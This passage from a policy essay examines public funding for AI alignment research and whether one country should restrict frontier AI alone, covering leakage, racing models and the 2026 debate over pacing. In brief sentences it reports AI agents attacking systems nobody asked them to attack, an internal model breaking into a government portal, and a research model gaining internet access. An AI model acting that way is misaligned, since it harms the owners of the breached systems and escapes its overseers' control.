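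The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closer to funding alignment directly. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, launched in 2023, offered $20 million, a quarter of it from the charity Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by improving its general performance. It also funds related work through ordinary grants, so the total is hard to establish. NSF's future budget is uncertain. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the House backed a 20% cut for 2027, while Senate appropriators proposed a modest rise.

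Other governments' spending is harder to compare. The table sets each budget for safety, including testing, beside a larger public commitment to developing or using AI:

| Government | AI safety | AI development and use |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million a year for AISI, before the extra £120 million | £1.6 billion over four years from its main research funder |
| United States | $11 million for CAISI in 2026 | $5 billion pledged for AI in science |
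| Canada | C$50 million over five years for its safety institute | About C$2.35 billion in the same 2024 package |
| European Union | €9 million contract to help test for severe risks | €20 billion planned for very large computing centres |
| Singapore | S$50 million for a digital trust centre, now its safety institute | Over S$1 billion across five years |

Japan's safety institute is part of a government technology agency, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions. Neither country has a clearly separate budget for alignment research. China's state-backed laboratories publish work on the subject, so China certainly spends some money on it.

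The British figure in the last column comes from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, and the American figure comes from Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Neither figure measures only spending on more capable AI, because the British money also covers uses such as medical imaging and may include some safety research, while the American pledge is for using AI in science. But even if the United States spread its $5 billion over ten years, it would spend about 45 times CAISI's current budget each year.

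### A rough total

The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI are the two largest programmes devoted to alignment in these figures. If the first spends its money over two years and the second over four, together they spend about $38 million a year. Adding the entire budgets of the British, American and Canadian institutes, including testing, brings the total to about $140 million. The lower figure includes some private money and the higher one may count some British money twice, but both leave out China, ordinary university grants and AISI's new £120 million. Public spending on alignment research itself is probably in the tens of millions of dollars a year, or a little over a hundred million.

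Developers may well spend more, but they do not publish comparable figures. If Anthropic spent 1% of its $18.8 billion computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 on alignment, that would be about $250 million a year. Companies' promises are a poor guide to their spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team within a year.

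Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a charitable grant of $160 million to a new alignment nonprofit, which is larger than most of these public budgets and more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, founded Resolution with researchers from another nonprofit and from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project.

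### Does free-riding explain the shortfall?

Britain spends £60 million (about $80 million) on its AI safety institute, seven times the budget of the American institute, CAISI. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so it spends more than 50 times as much relative to national output. If free-riding were the main problem, the United States, with the most to lose, should be paying the most, as it did in NATO, and Britain should have waited for it to act.

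The United States is more likely to be relying on American companies and charities, whose spending is not included in these public budgets, than free-riding on Britain. A government that seriously feared an AI catastrophe would be unlikely to leave the research to an ally to save $80 million a year.

Governments do not mention free-riding when they explain their funding. Gates and Szakal justify CAISI's funding increase by citing American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Members of Congress made a similar case in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), urging full funding of AI work at CAISI's parent agency to keep the country's lead. The UK Treasury cites national security and economic growth. This is only weak evidence against free-riding, because a government that was free-riding would be unlikely to say so. But nobody seems to be arguing that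 foreign spending makes domestic spending unnecessary. According to Transformer, Britain launched the Alignment Project a week after the White House had called for similar funding.

A better test is whether pooling raises total funding. If free-riding holds governments back, they should give more once others have committed. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million as partners joined, but OpenAI supplied nearly half of the increase and might have spent the money on alignment anyway. Britain's later £120 million did not depend on matching contributions. The fund therefore shows that partners will contribute to a pool, but not that pooling made anyone more willing to pay.

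Doubt about the risk fits the American record better. It makes sense for a government that is unsure whether the danger is real to fund tests before solutions, as the United States does through CAISI's budget. If doubt is the main obstacle to funding, spending should rise as evidence of danger accumulates, even without an international agreement. The increases in Britain and the American request for 2027 are consistent with this, although both countries might have had other reasons.

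A shortage of researchers would make extra money less useful. By one estimate, only about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving made $52 million of Resolution's grant conditional on hiring success and computing needs, so it evidently expected hiring could be difficult. Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit rates, and part of its founding team came from AISI. If new money mostly moves the same people between employers, it will buy much less safety than the funding totals suggest. Unspent grants and rising salaries would be evidence of a shortage, while a long queue of good but unfunded proposals would be evidence against one. Resolution plans to automate part of its research, and if that works, computing power could make up for some of the missing people.

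A good argument for making AI companies pay for alignment research is that they create the danger. But a company that funds its own safety research also chooses the questions and may keep the answers. OpenAI's own *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that work outside the leading companies is needed. A government could use a levy to make companies pay for independent research. At 0.5% of revenue, Anthropic alone would have paid $166 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than the higher estimate of annual public spending. If such a levy found wide support while general taxation did not, that would suggest governments were holding back because they thought companies should pay.

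Governments seem to regard it as an advantage when alignment research also speeds up capability, though in theory this could put them off funding it. CAISI promises in its request to accelerate innovation, and the British government expects alignment to increase trust in AI and therefore its use. The overlap may have more effect on which research gets funded than on the total amount. Work that makes products more reliable has more commercial backers than methods for safely shutting down a system that resists.

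Free-riding therefore explains little of the difference between Britain and the United States. It may explain more about countries with small budgets, which can expect others to do the research, and about why there is no joint programme on the scale that would suit the world as a whole. But the American or British government could fund the first hundred million dollars or so of research by itself next year, which would be faster than waiting for a treaty.

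### Paying for research together

Two of the five countries could fund the programme alone, each paying $50 million and gaining $60 million. The other three know this, so they have little reason to join, and a threat to cancel the programme unless all five pay would be hard to believe. Free-riding here makes the split of costs unfair but doesn't stop the research. It does more damage to larger programmes, which need more members before any member's benefit exceeds its share of the cost.

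#### Matching funds

In the example, a country that spends a dollar alone gets 60 cents' worth of safety. If a fund matched each dollar the country gave, the country would get $1.20 worth and so would gain by giving. Any match above 67 cents per dollar would be enough, but someone has to fund it. As a small precedent, Open Philanthropy, a charity, provided $1 for every $3 from the government in a joint programme with NSF.

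The much larger Global Fund fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. American law has long limited US contributions to about a third of its money, to give other donors a reason to contribute. The fund raised $15.7 billion in 2022 but only $11.3 billion in 2025, after the United States and Britain reduced their pledges. Linking donors' contributions can encourage them to give more, but it doesn't protect a fund when its largest donors cut back.

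#### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a shared AI institute. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, which settles in advance how much each one pays. Its convention requires it to make its results public and forbids military work. Its discoveries include the Higgs boson in 2012.

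The CERN model suits alignment research only partly. CERN's members share accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and their physicists get to use them, so members receive something besides published papers. Alignment researchers need access to the most advanced AI models, which belong to private companies. A joint laboratory could train its own, but it would then be another frontier developer. In 2025 the European Commission used the phrase "akin to a CERN for AI" to describe its planned computing centres, which were facilities for training very large AI models.

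ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a useful warning for alignment research, which may not have time for similar delays. China, Russia, the United States and the European Union are among its seven members, so rivals can evidently share a laboratory. But the members divided the manufacture of parts among their own industries, which made the work slow and hard to manage. The reactor was originally due to start in 2016, and research is now expected to begin in 2034.

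#### Shared computing

Governments can defend spending on computing power to voters more easily than grants that help everyone, because they can reserve the computing power for their own universities. The American program, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in 2024, and Roll Call reports that a House committee voted 29 to 0 to put it into law. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill too, worried that otherwise only large companies would be able to do advanced research. Britain plans to expand its shared computing twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

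Neither programme is mainly for alignment, so a government that wanted more alignment research would have to reserve a share of the chips for it. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the Alignment Project did this by offering £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At $3 per chip-hour, the credits would pay for about 250 advanced chips for a year, which is enough for many academic experiments but far too little to study a frontier model during training.

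#### The network of AI institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. At the launch, governments and charities announced more than $11 million for research on dealing with AI-generated images and text, not on alignment. The network has mainly run joint tests. One, led by Singapore, compared models' safeguards in ten languages and found them slightly weaker outside English. In December 2025 the members renamed the network after measurement and evaluation, which describes its work more accurately.

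The network has no research fund comparable to the Alignment Project. Its members could create one without building a laboratory, with each contributing in proportion to national income, as CERN's members do. If all ten contributed to a $100 million fund, Kenya would pay only about $200,000, and its government could have a say in which research gets done. Researchers in China, which is not a member, could use whatever the grantees published.

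## The case for and against one country restricting frontier AI alone

A government that does not want to wait for a treaty can restrict its own developers. Economists would call this a unilateral restriction, because no other country has promised to do the same. Opponents usually reply that the work will continue in countries that take less care. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the government restricts:

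| Measure | What the developer has to do | What a foreign rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Almost nothing |
| Pre-release testing | Let outsiders test a model before it goes on sale | Days or weeks |
| Licensing | Get permission to train or release a model | Little if the government approves, a large opening if it refuses |
| Limits on the pace of training | Wait, or use less computing power, between one model and the next | Weeks or months |
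| A full halt | Stop improving frontier models | As much time as the halt lasts |

In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). His objection may hold for a long halt, but it doesn't apply to requiring a company to publish its safety plan.

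### When a restriction moves the danger abroad

As with pathogen research, a restriction can backfire if the work moves to countries that do it less safely. Let *s* be the share of the restricted activity that moves abroad and *r* the ratio of its danger there to its danger at home. A halt that removes 100 units of risk at home adds 100 × *s* × *r* units abroad, so it lowers world risk only if *s* × *r* is below 1.

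| Share that moves (*s*) | Relative danger abroad (*r*) | *s* × *r* | World risk from the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | Falls by 40% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | Rises by 20% |

If foreign work is twice as dangerous as domestic work, a national halt increases total risk once more than half of the halted activity moves abroad. If only 14% moved, the average leakage rate that models find for carbon emissions, foreign work would have to be about seven times as dangerous to cancel the halt's benefit.

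It takes less leakage to cancel the benefit of a milder rule. Suppose a testing requirement cuts the risk from each unit of domestic activity by 20%, and foreign work is again twice as dangerous as domestic work without the rule. If 10% of the activity leaves, the 90 units that stay carry a risk of 72 and the 10 that leave carry 20, so the total falls from 100 to 92. If 20% leaves, the total rises to 104. The testing rule helps only if less than a sixth of the activity moves, whereas a halt helps if less than half does. But a testing rule gives companies much less reason to leave than a halt would.

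The test gives the same answer for a worldwide catastrophe whether a government counts everyone or only its own citizens, but the answers can differ for smaller accidents. If dangerous experiments moved from Nevada to a country with laxer rules, people in Nevada would be safer but people near the new site would be in more danger. A government that counted only its own citizens might therefore adopt a restriction that increased the total risk.

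### How much would move to China?

Nobody has measured *s* or *r* for frontier AI. The best clue to *s* is how soon Chinese developers could do the work that American developers had stopped, and the available measures disagree. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind.

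The gap in dangerous abilities looks wider. In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, scored 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A Chinese developer whose products nearly match American ones may therefore still be unable to reproduce the work an American regulator would most want to stop.

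China's smaller supply of chips also limits leakage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it competes with Chinese developers, but there is some support for it. In May 2025, China had about a fifth as much computing power in AI clusters as the United States, so its developers could not quickly replace all the work that a broad American halt would stop. They might be able to replace a narrower set of experiments, which would need only part of the country's chips, and they can get more computing power by smuggling chips or renting computers abroad.

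Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying China chips cannot offset its other strengths in AI. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. Chip controls will therefore probably restrain leakage less as Chinese companies learn to do more with each chip or to make better ones.

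American companies would find it hard to move. They depend on enormous data centres, and the US government can use export controls to stop them from taking chips or models elsewhere. Researchers can move much more easily. No frontier developer seems to have left a country because of AI safety rules, but the rules so far have been too light for this to prove much. Leakage is more likely to happen through foreign rivals growing while American companies wait.

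The other half of the test, *r*, is even less certain. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, so users can remove its safeguards, which makes foreign work more dangerous. But a weaker model can do less damage even with poor safeguards, and American practice is not especially cautious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *r* could be below 1 for a weak Chinese model and far above 2 for an open model as capable as the best American ones.

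### Would China slow down too?

Leakage could even be negative, meaning that an American restriction would slow foreign developers. The main reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

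*America First*, an essay, suggests that the United States might be able to slow AI worldwide without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from public American models. Asia Society doubts that copying American models explains most Chinese progress, since China has many researchers of its own and American companies also distill one another's models.

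Even if China's progress depends heavily on copying American models, an American halt would not slow it at once. The gap would narrow at first, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up. How much they slowed after that would depend on how well they could advance alone.

*America First* also points out that companies could slow their public releases while continuing to improve models internally, which would preserve the American lead. This would be a poor tradeoff for safety because it would reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from internal models, one of which broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June.

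### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, provide the best-known model of the fear that caution lets a reckless rival win. It works like this:

1. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins.
3. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
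4. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let *d* be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *x*, the rival can win with a safety level just below *x* − *d*, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *x*. The rival therefore overtakes the leader whenever *x* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose at most:

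*x* = *d* / *e*, or 1 if the lead is greater than the enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 40%. If it falls to 0.3, the leader chooses full safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely. They find that better information can too, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to reduce safety. This is a possible drawback of making companies publish their capabilities, but not of making them publish accident reports.

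The model's equations can also be used to argue for unilateral restriction, though they seem to support its opponents. If the leader's government imposes full safety whatever the rival does, then with a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the rival can win with a safety level just below 0.7. The less careful team wins, but the chance of disaster drops from 70% to about 30% because that team no longer has to cut safety so far to get ahead.

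The leader would still reject this restriction. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.3 to zero, because it considers losing as bad as disaster. Kenya would not win either way and might care much more about surviving than about who came first, so it would want the leader to accept the restriction. The race therefore creates its own cross-border externality, because the leader alone bears the harm of losing while the whole world shares the added safety.

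The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the rival can build safely if it chooses to, but a real rival might not know how. The size of the lead is fixed, although distillation would make the rival's progress depend on the leader's. There is only one race and one winner, so teams cannot learn from smaller accidents, verify a joint pause or punish a cheat. Safety only slows a team down in the model, whereas a real company may lose customers if it cannot control its models.

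### The 2026 argument over pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together.

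In September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, common limits in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic adopted the first step alone. In a June essay, he had already proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises that essay.

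*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block training as well as releases. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

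David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had already answered in September that the companies should slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, not government approval, to discipline the industry. *AI leaders beg* (Axios 2026) reports that he later called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit.

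Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. This suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good reason to have someone outside the industry write the rules. It is a weaker reason to reject a waiting period, which would most restrict the companies with the most capable models. Liability cannot discipline a company for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue.

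The companies have since tried some restraint. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that slowing down had hurt the company's competitive position.

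Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. These delays show that a developer can stop and restart without waiting for its rivals, but they were too short to show whether a rival would overtake a country that stopped for a year.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time the waiting periods would gain if companies kept to them as AI took over more of the research:

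| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that a pause's effect depends more on what the company stops doing than on how long the pause lasts.

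### What the country that goes first could lose

The most obvious risk for the United States in acting alone is losing its lead. If that lead is four months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, then on Lifland's figures a 60–90-day waiting period would use up about half of it by the time AI could automate AI research, and most or all of it by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. That is a serious loss from a measure much milder than a halt. But American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead may be longer, and China might slow down too.

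Losing the lead also matters less if China is competing mainly to apply AI rather than to build the best models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China has accepted a lag of one or two years in models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and other machines sooner. If so, a few months' delay at the frontier would change the outcome less than American politicians fear. This account now looks somewhat dated, since Chinese developers are much less than a year behind on many tests.

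Losing the lead would be most dangerous if the new leader took less care. A country can reduce the relative danger of foreign developers' work, the *r* in the leakage test, by publishing its safety methods. If foreign developers adopted them and *r* fell from 2 to 1.5, a halt could still reduce risk with leakage of up to two-thirds, rather than a half.

A country that has already stopped may also have less to offer in negotiations. If the United States had already paused, China might see little reason to give up anything in return. The United States could threaten to resume, and the threat would be credible because a government that wanted to stay ahead would have good reason to carry it out. But China could still prolong the talks while it caught up, so an American pause would need a deadline well before China could close the gap.

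### What it could gain

A country that restricts its own AI developers protects its citizens from those developers' mistakes. If the danger is large enough, that protection alone makes it worthwhile for the United States to stop a project, whatever China does. The exception is when stopping the American project causes a Chinese one that would not otherwise have happened and is at least as dangerous.

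A restriction can also let a leading country use its lead for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study deception and other failures in real systems. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A four-month lead is shorter than either, so the United States acting alone could have time for specific repairs, such as better containment, but probably not for solving alignment. If Lifland is right, no unilateral restriction will be enough.

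Other governments might copy the rules. New York, for example, took its definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged from California's. The rules could also spread without foreign legislation. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, shows that companies often apply European rules worldwide because making two versions of a product costs more. A home state's rules on training are even more likely to have this effect, since customers in Nairobi and New York usually use the same model.

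Other countries are more likely to copy rules that cost little than to copy a halt, and copying is hard to distinguish from independent action. China issued its rules for generative AI two years before California passed SB 53. In September 2026, it released an updated framework for AI risks while rejecting American proposals for pacing, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing clearly has its own reasons to regulate AI, so the next Chinese law might owe little to an American one.

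Finally, going first could prove that a country is sincere about restraint, but the Chinese response to Amodei shows how easily this can fail. His September essay called for restraint but also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry called his warnings about Chinese AI "fearmongering" (Associated Press 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial (quoted in The Straits Times 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

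Two of the arguments for restriction conflict. Chip controls reduce leakage, which strengthens the case for acting alone, but they also make American restraint look like an attempt to hold China down and so weaken its value as a sign of good faith. A government could reduce this conflict by restricting its own companies first and asking for nothing in return. Amodei's proposal was easier to dismiss because his company would profit from weaker Chinese competition.

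Some senior Chinese experts support limits on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, said "Development is paramount". But Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's waiting period addresses a similar danger. Gong Ke, another senior expert, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but called for mandatory incident reporting. An American restriction on self-improving systems might therefore get more support in China than a general slowdown.

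### Promises that depend on other countries

A government can avoid some of the risk of going first by making a conditional commitment, which binds it only if others join. Suppose that when the United States or China makes its own developers wait 90 days, it loses 4 units of benefit, and each country gains 3 units from the added safety. A country that waits alone ends up 1 unit worse off. If both wait, each ends up 6 − 4 = 2 units better off. A country that promises to wait only if the other does will gain 2 units or nothing, so it can safely make the offer.

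Anthropic has set similar conditions for a pause. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company wants well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. Verification is essential because a country loses 1 again if it keeps its promise while the other secretly breaks its own. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Persuading Washington and Beijing to admit the same auditors would be much harder.

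The weakness of a conditional promise is that nothing happens until somebody else accepts it. Lifland instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, trying hard to negotiate, and resuming as slowly as is safe if China is determined to race. In the example, the United States loses 1 for each period it pauses during the talks and would gain 20 from an agreement that lasted ten periods. Pausing for one period is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, and the loss would be much larger if China used the period to take the lead.

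Congress could combine the two approaches. A law might impose a 14-day waiting period immediately and extend it to 90 days when the president certified that Chinese developers observed the same limit. The short period would show good faith with little burden on American companies, and it would give them practice at complying before compliance mattered more. The prospect of the longer period would give China a reason to negotiate.

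The US–China dialogue and incident mechanism offers a channel for such a bargain, at least on paper, but Kanchwala describes its current status as unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject at the Apec summit in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed there on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

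Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development. IFP, another think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Gong suggests that the two countries start more modestly, by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. That would test whether each side answers the other's messages before either has to trust the other to slow down.

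### What countries without frontier developers can do

Most affected states have no frontier AI development to halt, but some can set conditions on things that developers want, most importantly access to customers. If a third of Anthropic's revenue still comes from outside the United States, foreign customers provided about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Kenya alone buys too little to influence the company, but a group of countries that made the same demand as the European Union would be much harder to ignore.

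How much a group of countries can demand from a developer depends on how much profit the developer makes there. Suppose it makes $200 million a year. If the group requires prompt warnings of dangerous incidents, which cost the developer $20 million a year, the developer will comply. If the group requires a delay that costs $2 billion, the developer will leave the market and train the model anyway. Market access is therefore more useful for getting warnings, test results and safeguards in local languages than for slowing frontier development.

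The chip supply chain gives a few countries more power to act alone. Developers depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A developer that moved from California to Abu Dhabi would still need both, so restrictions on new chips would be much harder to avoid by moving than restrictions on developers. But they wouldn't affect chips already in use, and they would give China another reason to build its own chipmaking machines.

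Washington could retaliate if Taiwan or the Netherlands used this power, because Taiwan depends on American weapons and ASML's machines contain American technology. TSMC and ASML would also lose sales. A threat to cut off chips to force an American halt would therefore be hard to believe. A request that buyers report serious incidents to every country in danger would be easier to make and to grant.

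Countries without a frontier developer also have an advantage in verification, because neither the United States nor China is racing them. The two are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres, but both might accept inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology. Kenya belongs to the international network of these institutes, so it could take part without a frontier company of its own.

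This preparation may matter most after something goes wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments that had already agreed on inspectors, definitions and a draft text could then act within weeks. Otherwise they would have to negotiate all three during the emergency, and the home states would probably write the rules alone.
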